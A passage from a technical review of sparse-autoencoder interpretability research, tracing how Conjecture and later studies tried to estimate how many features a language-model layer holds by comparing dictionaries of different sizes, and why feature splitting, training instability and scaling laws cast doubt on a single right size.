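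In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) later studied the simplest case by training autoencoders with a single element on data with two perpendicular features. The element could learn one feature or a mixture of both. When the features were independent, it learned the more common one exactly, and the decoder's bias absorbed the average contribution of the other feature. Conjecture's decoder had no bias, so its small dictionaries may have behaved somewhat differently.

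Chanin and colleagues then made the second feature active on 20 per cent of inputs with the first feature and 10 per cent of the others. With an L1 coefficient of 0.001, the element learned a mixture of the two features, but with a coefficient of 0.1 it learned the correct one. The stronger penalty helped because an element that also responds to the second feature is active more often. It did not help when the second feature appeared only with the first, or when the two tended not to appear together.

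These results make Huben's explanation plausible for Conjecture's toy data, in which the features were active almost independently. The setting he picked out also had a fairly strong penalty, with a coefficient of 0.18. For 256 elements in 256 dimensions, this coefficient is the same in the averaged and the summed loss.

In language models, however, small dictionaries seem to contain mixtures. Chanin and colleagues added 64 elements to dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and continued training them. They also trained the original dictionaries for just as long, and measured how much further the old elements moved along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. An old element that contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own element.

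On Gemma, the effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 elements or fewer, but it did not reach zero at any size tested, from 128 to 65,536 elements. In a separate test, a single element added to a dictionary of 8,192 responded to style sheets in web pages. The old element that lost most of this direction seemed to respond to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

Mixtures like these may hardly affect the agreement score. When the second feature appeared only with the first, the single element's similarity to the second was about a quarter of its similarity to the first. If the element contained only these two features, its cosine similarity with the first was 1/√(1 + 1/16), or 0.97. A larger dictionary that separated the two features would still match this element almost perfectly. Agreement would fall to 0.71 only if the element mixed the two features equally.

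The four cases also omit pairs of dictionaries that are both too small, although Conjecture's average over all larger dictionaries includes such pairs. Correlations in the data could produce the same blends of features in both dictionaries, which would then agree on incorrect features.

### Low agreement in the language model

In December 2022, the team applied the test to the second layer of its small language model. Agreement was low at every setting, so dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different elements. The plot showed a faint "finger" of higher values, as the toy data had. But the finger might have continued beyond the largest dictionary the team had trained, so the team drew no firm conclusion about the right dictionary size.

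The finger's missing end is hard to interpret because even the largest dictionaries for this layer had no dead elements in the earlier test. The predicted fall in agreement comes mainly from dead elements, so it might not appear even if a dictionary were far too large. The finger therefore adds little support to the figure of 100,000 features.

Low agreement doesn't show that the sizes were wrong either. The argument assumes that a dictionary of the right size learns the true features, but Plascencia found that it can fail to. In 200 training runs on artificial data, no dictionary recovered all 256 known features. The runs covered ten combinations of dictionary size, penalty and the degree to which some features appeared only with others. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the elements usually stayed far from the true features, with median best similarities of 0.5 to 0.7. These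 similarities are not far above chance, since the formula gives 0.42 for 256 directions in 64 dimensions, as in these data.

Two imperfect dictionaries can agree less with each other than with the true features. Suppose an element in each dictionary has a similarity of 0.6 with the same true feature, and their errors are unrelated. The similarity between the two elements is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. With similarities of 0.9, it would be 0.81. Moderate errors in both dictionaries can therefore lower agreement at every size.

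The Conjecture team suspected that the language model's activations were much noisier than its toy data. It suggested training several dictionaries from different random starts, or on different samples of activations, and averaging their most similar elements. Averaging would reduce errors that differ between runs, but not errors that all the runs share. The team also suggested training for longer, because the elements might still have been changing after the loss had almost settled.

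The chance level is also uncertain for these activations. The formula applies to random directions whose entries are as often negative as positive, but the team described its language model activations as usually positive. If the entries of two random directions followed the positive half of a normal distribution, their cosine similarity would be about 0.64 on average. Dictionary elements may not follow this distribution, but some of their agreement could come from a shared tendency towards positive entries. A researcher could estimate the chance level by comparing random dictionaries whose elements have the same average direction as the learned ones.

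### Duplicates and the spread behind the average

As Conjecture recognised, MMCS does not penalise duplicates, so several elements of the smaller dictionary can share one best match in the larger one. One remedy is to match elements one to one, choosing the pairs that maximise total similarity. *SynthSAEBench* matches dictionary elements with true features this way. It also reports the number of distinct best matches divided by the number of elements, which would be one half for a dictionary that contains each feature twice.

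*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared dictionaries of equal size, trained on Pythia-160M from different random seeds, both with one-to-one matching and with matching that lets several features share a match. Allowing shared matches raised the average similarity only slightly, so duplicates were evidently not a large problem in those dictionaries. However, one-to-one matching would not reveal duplicates if both dictionaries contained the same copies.

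*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) lets an element have several partners. It gives each element a weight proportional to the average square of its activation, and scales the weights in each dictionary to add up to 1. It then moves the weight of one dictionary onto the other in the way that minimizes a total penalty, where moving weight between less similar elements adds a larger penalty. No element can receive more than its own weight, so many copies cannot all be matched to the same low-weight partner. Each element's contribution to the total penalty shows where the dictionaries disagree.

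However, this method would not improve Conjecture's test. A dead element has an average squared activation of zero, so it would get no weight and could not lower the measured agreement. The fall in agreement that is supposed to reveal an oversized dictionary would therefore disappear.

Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that two elements can have identical directions yet never be active on the same input, even in dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly. MMCS would count them as a perfect match. In practice, directional similarity and activation similarity can be closely related. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 elements for GPT-2. Among pairs of elements with a directional similarity above 0.5, directional similarity accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in activation similarity.

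In that comparison, 657 of the larger dictionary's elements had no close match in the smaller one. They could be features that the smaller dictionary lacks, but Conjecture's score leaves them out because it starts from the smaller dictionary. Matching in the other direction would include them but wouldn't show which size is right. On the toy data, a dictionary of 512 true features would score about 0.6 against one of 256, because half its elements match perfectly and half match by chance. A dictionary of 1,024 elements would score about the same against one of 512 if half of it were surplus. Telling these cases apart would require checking whether the unmatched elements are active and represent anything.

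The average can also hide how much the individual matches vary. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries with expansion factors of 8 and 16 for a model trained on molecules. In layer 1, the average similarity was 0.94, and more than 80 per cent of the smaller dictionary's elements had a match above 0.9. In layers 3 to 5, the average fell only to about 0.90, but the share of elements with a match above 0.9 fell to between 55 and 65 per cent. *research update sparse autoencoder features are bimodal* reports a distribution with two peaks.

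Individual matches could be more useful than their average for estimating the number of features. In the toy example, a researcher would count 512 close matches in the dictionary of 1,024 elements and 512 again in a dictionary of 2,048. Duplicates would inflate the count, so the researcher would have to remove near-identical elements first.

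## Did smaller models and longer training rescue the methods?

None of the three methods gave a clear result on Conjecture's language model, and the team's interim report ends by listing possible reasons. The largest dictionaries might still have been too small, or training might have stopped before the dictionary elements settled, even though the loss had almost stopped falling. Other possible reasons concerned the toy data, which had few features per dimension and perhaps too little difference between common and rare features.

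The list also included background noise and feature directions that vary between inputs, which would be more serious problems for the whole approach. If a feature has no single direction, two dictionaries can disagree without either being wrong. Conjecture suggested adding noise and shifting directions to the toy data to see whether the toy plots would then resemble those from the language model. It also suggested training a transformer on a simple algorithmic task, which should need fewer features than natural language. Clear readings on that task would suggest that the problem was the number of features, and unclear readings would suggest that it was the MLP activations themselves.

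A group of readers also raised the possibility that the language model was too small or too briefly trained to have developed clean features. In that case, better autoencoders would not help.

In early 2023 the team followed up on some of these ideas by changing the language model, the number of features per dimension in the toy data, and how common each feature was. The team did not list noise, shifting directions or an algorithmic task among its changes.

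### A language model with 16 dimensions

For the follow-up, Sharkey and colleagues trained a tiny language model that still had six layers, but whose main activation vector had 16 dimensions instead of 256. The autoencoders used the third layer's MLP activations, which had 64 dimensions. The new toy data also had 64 dimensions, with 512 true features, or eight per dimension.

The frequencies of the toy features now followed a power law instead of an exponential decay. In a simple power law, a feature's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, which gives a few very common features and a long tail of rare ones. Among 512 features, the first is twice as common as the second, and the 256th is twice as common as the last. With the earlier exponential decay of 1 per cent per feature, the 256th would be about 13 times as common as the last.

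This time the plots from the toy data and the language model looked much more alike. The team very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per dimension of the MLP. It suspected that the earlier plots had differed because the autoencoders in its interim report were severely undertrained. Sharkey still strongly suspected this when he later looked back on the work.

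The result does not show that undertraining was the cause, because too much else had changed. The toy data had become more like what the team expected of a real network, which may explain some of the convergence. The tiny model probably also had far fewer features to find.

Unrelated elements also score higher by chance when there are fewer dimensions. By the earlier formula, the best match among 2,048 random directions scores about 0.12 in 1,024 dimensions, 0.24 in 256 and 0.49 in 64. The interim report's toy data had 256 dimensions and its MLP probably had 1,024, so unrelated elements would have scored about twice as high on the toy data as on the language model. In the follow-up both had 64, which removed this difference but raised both scores. A cleaner test would have kept the original model and toy data and changed only the length of training.

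### How firm was the count of 600?

The team also labelled some elements by hand and estimated that about 600 were easy to label. The slides give a random sample of 31 labels. Many are specific, such as Greek letters, the 9 in dates that begin with 19, and the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". But the team marked six of the 31 as polysemantic or possibly so, and a seventh as possibly broken or dead. At least four more have labels that combine unrelated things. One responds to the word "parking" and the token "Im", and another to August, March and the word "section".

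That leaves about 20 clear elements, or 65 per cent of the sample. The numbering runs up to 984, so the dictionary probably had about 1,000 elements, and 65 per cent of that is close to the team's figure. However, a sample of 31 has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the dictionary could have had anywhere from roughly 480 to 820 clear elements.

Even an exact count of clear elements could differ from the number of true features. In the sample, three elements relate to scores or upvotes, and three others to full stops in particular places. We can't tell from the labels whether the elements in each group are separate features of the model or whether the dictionary split one feature among several elements.

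### The replication of June 2023

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs wrote and published their own. They first repeated the toy experiments in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. A couple of weeks later, they repeated the work on a small language model in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023).

Their transformer had six layers, a main activation vector of 32 numbers and 128 MLP dimensions. It predicted text poorly. Its final loss of 5.13 means it was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 169 equally likely ones. We may learn little about a capable model's features by studying those found in such a weak one.

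Like Conjecture, Cunningham and Riggs compared each dictionary with larger ones, but they also looked at the scores of individual elements. The scores formed two groups, one close to 1 and the other between about 0.25 and 0.4, with few elements in between. Random directions would give scores in the lower range. The earlier formula gives 0.36 for the best of 4,096 random directions in 128 dimensions.

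Most elements in the 512-element dictionary had a nearly identical counterpart in larger dictionaries. Most elements in the 2,048-element dictionary had no such counterpart in the 4,096-element one, and many of these unmatched elements never activated. But the 2,048-element dictionary had more close matches in total than the 512-element one.

Two dictionaries that had simply copied the MLP's individual neurons would match perfectly but reveal nothing new, so Cunningham and Riggs measured how many neurons each direction involves. The measure is 1 for a single neuron and 128 for a direction spread evenly over all of them. Elements with close matches averaged 85, unmatched elements 83 and random directions 82, so the dictionaries had not copied the neurons.

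They also tested whether undertraining explained the disagreement between larger dictionaries, with mixed results. Average agreement rose with more training, but so slowly that they could not tell whether the dictionaries would ever agree completely. The number of elements with a match above 0.9 grew more noticeably. They suggested freezing the elements that had already converged and strongly disturbing the rest, so that further training might turn them into something useful.

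### From the right size to the elements that recur

Robert Huben examined the two groups more closely in *research update sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*. He used six dictionaries that Cunningham had trained on the same small transformer, with sizes from 256 to 8,192 and different random starts. For scores below 0.5, the distribution was almost the same as for random dictionaries of the same sizes. So the elements in the low group are about as unrelated to the larger dictionary as random directions are.

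The same elements also tended to match in different comparisons, so a close match was rarely an accident of one training run. When Huben compared the 1,024-element dictionary with those of 2,048 and 4,096 elements, most of its elements scored either about 1 against both or about 0.3 against both.

More than 90 per cent of the elements in the smallest dictionary had a close match, compared with less than 25 per cent in the dictionary of 4,096. Larger dictionaries had more matched elements, but the number of unmatched elements grew faster.

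Average agreement can be a misleading guide to dictionary size. Only seven elements in the dictionary of 256 scored below 0.5. If we count each close match as 1 and every other element as 0.33, the average is about 0.98 for this dictionary and at most about 0.5 for the one with 4,096. Choosing the highest average would favour 256 elements, although the larger dictionary may have held up to about four times as many recurring elements.

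According to Conjecture's account of oversized dictionaries, the number of close matches should stop growing once the dictionary has room for every feature. In the small transformer, the number was still growing at the largest sizes Huben could compare, so the comparison gave no estimate of the total number of features.

A researcher could still use the matches without such an estimate, by training a deliberately oversized dictionary and keeping only the elements that recur in another run. The size then matters less, because the extra elements do little harm once they have been identified. If the scores form two well-separated groups, the exact threshold for a match hardly matters either. The aim is then to find which elements recur rather than the right size, which requires training at least two dictionaries.

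*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) repeats the comparison with much larger dictionaries. It counts how many elements have a match in a second dictionary of the same size, trained from a different random start, and how many have a match in every larger dictionary.

| Dictionary size | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
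| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As the dictionary grows, the share of its features that recur across runs falls, but their number keeps growing, as it did in the small transformer. The last column is harder to compare between rows, because the smallest dictionary has to match more dictionaries than the others do. Its values hardly depend on the random start; repeating the count from the second run gave 57.2, 72.7 and 48.8 per cent.

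### What about the elements that do not recur?

Huben thought the unmatched elements might be dead, might be fitting noise, or might represent real features that the larger dictionary had missed, but he had no evidence to choose between these explanations. If the third were right, a researcher who kept only recurring elements would discard real features.

Riggs (2023), in *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM*, found some evidence on Pythia-70M, a language model trained by others and much larger than the custom ones. He studied an MLP layer with 2,048 dimensions, estimated that his dictionary had learned more than 600 features, and expected that 8,000 to 16,000 could be learned. His 600 resembles the earlier figure from Sharkey and colleagues only by coincidence. They were estimating how many clear elements their dictionary held for a whole layer of a tiny model, while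 Riggs was counting a small part of the features he expected to find.

Riggs carefully tested one element that had a match of about 0.99 in another dictionary. It seemed to detect the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. He examined both weak and strong activations and found that the element responded only faintly to the dollar sign in a phrase about a tariff. Adding the word "sold" to a mathematical phrase sharply reduced the element's activation. When he removed the element's direction from the model's activations, only predictions of LaTeX-related tokens seemed to change.

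He gave the other elements much less attention, spending about two minutes on each of the 70 with the highest match scores. Those 70 are less than an eighth of the 600 and the most likely to look good. The total therefore rests mainly on the assumption that elements with close matches are real features.

Riggs could not check most of the poorly matched elements because they activated fewer than ten times in 500,000 tokens, usually not at all. He called these dead, but his test was short compared with the 10 million tokens that Gao and colleagues use. Some of the poorly matched elements that did activate looked meaningful. One responded to "rom" and affected only the predictions for what came next, such as the "berg" that completes a name. After training other dictionaries on more data, Riggs found more cases like this, in which one dictionary contained a feature that another lacked.

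*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a later study with better tools, found the same. Two dictionaries of 32,768 elements for Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of their elements. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of the elements in a typical dictionary still appeared in no other run. Many of these could be explained well. One element detected abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, yet the element paired with it in the second run had a similarity of only about 0.1. So finding an element in several runs can support the claim that it is real, but failing to find it again is only weak evidence against that claim.

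### How far longer training goes

The 2023 studies could not show how much of the disagreement would disappear with more training. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer comparison in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained three dictionaries of 8,192 elements on Pythia-70M from different random starts and compared them at several points in training. They called an element stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs, and unstable if it had no such match in either. After excluding elements that matched in only one run or rarely activated, they found that 15 per cent of the remaining elements were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after 1 billion.

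This makes undertraining a very plausible cause of Conjecture's low agreement. At 50 million tokens, Lim and colleagues had used about 6,100 activation vectors per dictionary element. Conjecture had about 150 per element for its dictionaries of 100,000 elements, although it may have used each vector more than once. The comparison is inexact because Lim and colleagues used TopK autoencoders and compared dictionaries of equal size.

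However, long training could still leave few elements stable if the sparsity was wrong. After 1 billion tokens, about 64 per cent of all elements were stable with 64 active elements per input, but only 3.4 per cent were with 256. Most of the elements had died at 256, which partly explains the low figure, but even among those that still activated, only about 16 per cent were stable.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained for longer. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 elements on GPT-2 and recorded how often each element reappeared in the other runs. The distribution again had two peaks, with many elements reappearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. After about 1 billion tokens, roughly 10 per cent of the elements reappeared in at most 5 per cent of runs. After 10 billion, the share was still about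 8 per cent and had nearly stopped falling.

The L1 penalty that Conjecture used does not seem to be the obstacle. At a similar sparsity, L1 autoencoders had only 0.3 per cent of such elements, and 81 per cent of their elements reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, compared with 52 per cent for TopK. Their reconstructions were worse, explaining 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK.

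Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, and far fewer elements recurred. Recurrence therefore depends on something the language model has learned, not just on the autoencoder and the text.

Gerasimov and colleagues explain the remaining disagreement in a way that is close to Conjecture's worry about features without a fixed direction. The elements that rarely reappeared pointed in different directions in each run, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space. To see how this could happen, the researchers built toy data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had ordinary directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The runs found the first 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but each divided it up differently, and an element for one of the 20 features reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.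 Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable element in a language model arises this way. Where one does, longer training may never bring the runs into agreement, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

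## Is there one right dictionary size to find?

All three of Conjecture's methods assume that a layer has a fixed, finite set of features, and that a large enough dictionary will learn them. Later work gives many reasons to doubt this. Some results suggest that no fixed set of features exists, while others are consistent with a fixed set that current training fails to find. The best size may also depend on what a researcher wants the dictionary for, whether or not a fixed set exists.

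### Extra elements can lower the loss

Even if the data come from a fixed set of features, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty can gain from having more elements than features. In the earlier two-feature example, one element halfway between the features represented the pair with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, instead of two coefficients that add up to 2. That tilted dictionary had no elements for the separate features, so it lowered the average penalty only if the two occurred together often enough. A larger dictionary can keep both original elements and add one for the pair. This lowers the penalty whenever the pair occurs and leaves it unchanged at other times, however rare the pair is. The 512 features in Conjecture's toy data form 130,816 pairs, so a dictionary could grow to more than 250 times the true size before every pair had its own element.

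In practice, the encoder limits this. Suppose the two features have strengths a and b. If each strength is always 0 or 1, the encoder can give the pair's element the coefficient √2·ReLU(a + b − 1) and the first feature's own element ReLU(a − b), which is zero when both features are active. If the strengths vary, the ideal coefficient for the pair is √2 times the smaller of a and b, which a single ReLU unit can't compute. Elements for pairs should therefore be most useful when features are either present or absent.

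*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives an example in which the combinations replace the features. A network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six elements needs two of them for a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". A dictionary of nine can have an element for every coloured shape, so it needs only one, and a sparsity penalty favours using fewer. With 30 colours and 30 shapes, there would be 60 features and 900 combinations. A fixed limit on the number of active elements also favours combinations, because representing a blue square with one element instead of two lets another element be active.

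In these examples, the true number of features is known, but a dictionary larger than that number still has the lowest loss. Failure to settle at one size is therefore weak evidence that no fixed set of features exists.

### How one element becomes many

The best-known sign that there may be no single right size is feature splitting, in which one element of a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements. Their smallest dictionary had one element for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-element dictionary had three base64 elements, and the 16,384-element dictionary had many more.

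Of the three elements, one responded mainly to letters in base64 text, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The element for digits was much less likely to predict another digit. Bricken and colleagues traced this to how the model's input is cut into tokens. Neighbouring digits usually share a token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. At least part of the split therefore matches a difference in what the model predicts.

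Elements for technical writing both split and merged as the dictionary grew, so splitting doesn't always form a tree. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred elements that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics.

Bricken and colleagues considered two explanations for such elements. The L1 penalty may be creating combinations that the network does not use, as in the example of the blue square. Or the network may really have a separate feature for "the" in physics. If it represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add their effects on the next word, making both words that follow "the" and words common in physics more likely. A dedicated feature would let it predict words that fit both, such as "Lagrangian", more sharply. The team believed this second explanation was at least part of the answer. If so, some of the hundred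 elements are true features, and a researcher who merged them to tidy the dictionary would lose information.

The team hypothesized that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of it. In that case, finding the exact number matters less than Conjecture had supposed. But the team also wrote that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question. A feature might be a continuous family instead of a single direction, like the circle that autoencoders cut into arcs, in which case no finite list would be uniquely right. Observing that features split is not enough to tell whether there is an ideal set or a continuous family. The largest dictionaries, with 256 elements per neuron, were still finding new and rarer features.

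### The error keeps falling

Once a dictionary has captured every feature, making it larger should stop reducing the reconstruction error, or at least reduce it much more slowly. Gao and colleagues instead found that the error follows regular scaling laws in dictionary size and the number of active elements. Larger autoencoders also generally did better on their measures of element quality. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes their result as a power law that holds only when few elements are active relative to the size of the model. Larger language models also needed more elements to reach the same error.

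If the error falls as a power law in dictionary size, there is no natural size at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studies vectors that represent whole texts, finds such a law when the number of active elements is fixed. The error is proportional to the dictionary size raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18, so doubling the dictionary reduces the error by 8 to 12 per cent. Halving the error would take a dictionary roughly 50 to 320 times as large.

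The autoencoders for GPT-2 in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* follow a similar pattern:

| Dictionary size | Average number of active elements (L0) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

L0 hardly changes after the first row, so the later gains don't come from using more elements at once. Each fourfold increase in size helps less than the one before, but there is no obvious size at which to stop.

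A finite set of features could produce the same curve. Suppose a feature's frequency is proportional to its rank^−1.15, and a dictionary of m elements captures the m most common features. The missing features then account for a share of the activity roughly proportional to m^−0.15, an exponent within the range measured on text vectors. The curve would bend only when the dictionary could hold nearly all the features. A smooth curve may therefore mean that every dictionary so far has been too small. It may also mean that larger dictionaries are adding combinations of features, which also reduce the error when the number of active elements is limited.

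### New features and recombined ones

Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and their co-authors tried to separate these possibilities in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They added single elements from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the error falls, the element carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the element duplicates something the smaller dictionary already represents, and it should replace an old element instead.

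They found both kinds. For example, one element in the GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 was for the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this element was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger dictionary's error rose half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was evidently missing something, as one would expect if a fixed set of features exists and 768 elements are too few.

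Other elements closely resembled two or more elements of the smaller dictionary, as an element for blue squares would. To look for such combinations, Leask and his co-authors trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. This "meta" autoencoder had 2,304 elements and used about four to describe each direction. It broke an element for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. Given descriptions of an element's parts, a language model picked the right element from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

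This is reasonable evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, but it doesn't show that Einstein has no feature of his own. The meta autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, leaving much of what distinguishes them unexplained. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that a network may give related features similar directions because those features lead to similar predictions. A true Einstein feature could then partly overlap with one for scientists.

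Leask and his co-authors conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features. A dictionary can start combining some features while it is still missing others, so enlarging it adds missing features but also combines more of them. This is strong evidence against a right size for the autoencoders they tested, which covered only two language models. The researchers remain unsure whether the networks themselves have a fixed set of basic features.

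### When the right features are already known

A failure of training is easier to recognise when a good dictionary is already available. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built one by hand for a narrow task, in which GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Each sentence has three relevant properties: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. They computed a direction for each value of each property by averaging the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average.

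As few as three of these directions were enough to approximate an activation well. Replacing one direction with another, for example to change "Mary" to a different name, had the intended effect on the model's prediction more than 80 per cent of the time. This shows that a small, sparse and useful dictionary existed, though it may not be the only valid one, since people chose the three properties.

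Sparse autoencoders trained on the same sentences did not recover it. The order of the names has only two possible values, but the autoencoders typically used many more than two elements to represent it, most without a clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this over-splitting in toy models, where they controlled the data.

The autoencoders also missed features. One part of the model represents both the name that appears once and the name that appears twice, and removing either affects the output about equally. Yet the autoencoders had many elements for individual names that appeared once and few for names that appeared twice. The researchers tried a wide grid of dictionary sizes and L1 coefficients, but this didn't solve the problem. The directions for the missing names were slightly shorter, so the researchers weakened the stronger directions. The more they weakened them, the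 more of the missing names the autoencoders found.

In this case, no dictionary size in the grid would have been right. The useful features existed, but a small difference in strength was enough to make training miss many of them. The result comes from a single task with its own training data, and the researchers did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively. Still, it is some of the clearest evidence that training can miss good features for reasons unrelated to dictionary size.

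### What differences between runs can show

Disagreement between runs is harder to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared two dictionaries of about 131,000 elements for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starts, and found that they shared 30 per cent of their elements. For Pythia-160M, the shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew or as more elements were active at once, and rose with longer training.

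Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. There could still be a fixed set of features, because each run might find a different part of it. Nevertheless, they recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model truly uses.

Elements that rarely recur across runs seem to matter less than the others. Gerasimov and colleagues removed elements from a GPT-2 dictionary and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Stable elements, which recurred in nearly every run, were active about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, which almost never recurred. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed four times as many unstable elements, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage. Automatic descriptions of the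 unstable elements more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while those of the stable elements more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

They then built a more repeatable dictionary by pooling the elements from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the 16,384 most likely to recur. After a little more training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the least repeatable elements did much worse. Song and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that consistency between runs is achievable and propose measuring it.

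These results weaken the case that dictionaries are arbitrary, since a more consistent dictionary can exist even when ordinary training doesn't find it. However, Gerasimov and colleagues fixed the size in advance, so their method doesn't determine how many elements a dictionary should have. Further training also moved some of the chosen elements towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

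### Scores that do not identify the size

Scoring dictionaries of different sizes and keeping the best works only if the score reflects the network's own features. As Gerasimov and colleagues point out, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders can yield plausible automatic explanations even for transformers with random weights. Standard quality measures can give similar results for random and trained networks.

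A random network has learned nothing from text, but its activations still depend on the input, so a dictionary trained on them can pick out particular words. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, many of the resulting dictionary elements responded to a single word or symbol. They could not make sense of most of the others, so careful reading did reveal a difference between the shuffled network and the trained one. But the dictionary size with the best automatic explanations might suit the patterns in the text better than it suits what the network has learned.

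Ramírez and Sapiro used description length to choose a dictionary size long before sparse autoencoders, and it does not depend on anyone reading the elements. Bricken and colleagues tried a version that adds the information needed to describe the autoencoder to that needed to describe the data. The total did not generally correlate with how interpretable or sparse the elements were. Some runs with hundreds of active elements per input had lower totals than sparser runs because their reconstructions were better. Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) later returned to description length to choose the size of a sparse autoencoder. Some size will always give the shortest description, so the method can give a definite answer even if there is no true number of features, and finding that size is not evidence that the network has that many features.

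### A theory in which the features are fixed

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg make the strongest recent case for a fixed set of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a set of M, with non-negative strengths. Their central theorem is that any dictionary with fewer than M elements that reproduces every activation exactly must use at least 2K of them on some input. No dictionary of any size can reproduce every activation exactly using fewer than K elements each time.

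In the simplest case, K = 1, every activation lies along one of M directions. A dictionary with fewer than M elements has no element for at least one direction, so it needs two or more elements to reproduce an activation there. The proof for larger K connects each true direction to the elements that another dictionary uses to reproduce it. If no input needs 2K elements, one can pair each true direction with its own element, so the other dictionary must have at least M elements. For K = 50, removing one element from a complete dictionary would force some input to use 100 elements.

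The result is surprising because one might expect a slightly smaller dictionary to need only slightly more elements per input. The result depends on two conditions besides exact reconstruction.

The features must be rich, which means that every combination of K features occurs and their strengths vary freely. The coloured shapes fail this condition because their strengths never vary and nothing is both red and blue. So although K = 2, a dictionary of the nine combinations needs only one element per input. If the amounts of blue and squareness varied independently, a single direction could not represent every blue square.

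The theorem also requires that no combination of up to 2K elements in a dictionary comes close to cancelling out. A dictionary breaks this rule if it has an element for a pair of features as well as one for each feature, since subtracting 0.71 times each separate element from the pair element leaves nothing. The theorem therefore excludes the oversized dictionaries that an L1 penalty can favour from its comparison, but nothing in ordinary training prevents them. Its result protects more against dictionaries that are too small than against those that are too large.

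Real autoencoders are also imperfect and may have far fewer than M elements. Peng and his co-authors prove a separate result for this case, which they call the recovery principle. If a dictionary of m elements has the right K and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The result also requires that no feature always appear with another, although they prove a similar result for some hierarchies.

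The strength of this guarantee depends on the number of rare features. Ignoring an unknown constant, if frequency is proportional to rank to the power −2, a dictionary of 131,072 elements is guaranteed to recover about 360 features. With the power −1.15, which would match the slow fall in error on text vectors, the same formula gives about five. The authors acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and their simulated autoencoders recovered far more features than it guarantees. The theorem gives a reason to expect some stable elements, but it can't explain why most of a dictionary would be stable.

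### Do real models behave as the theory predicts?

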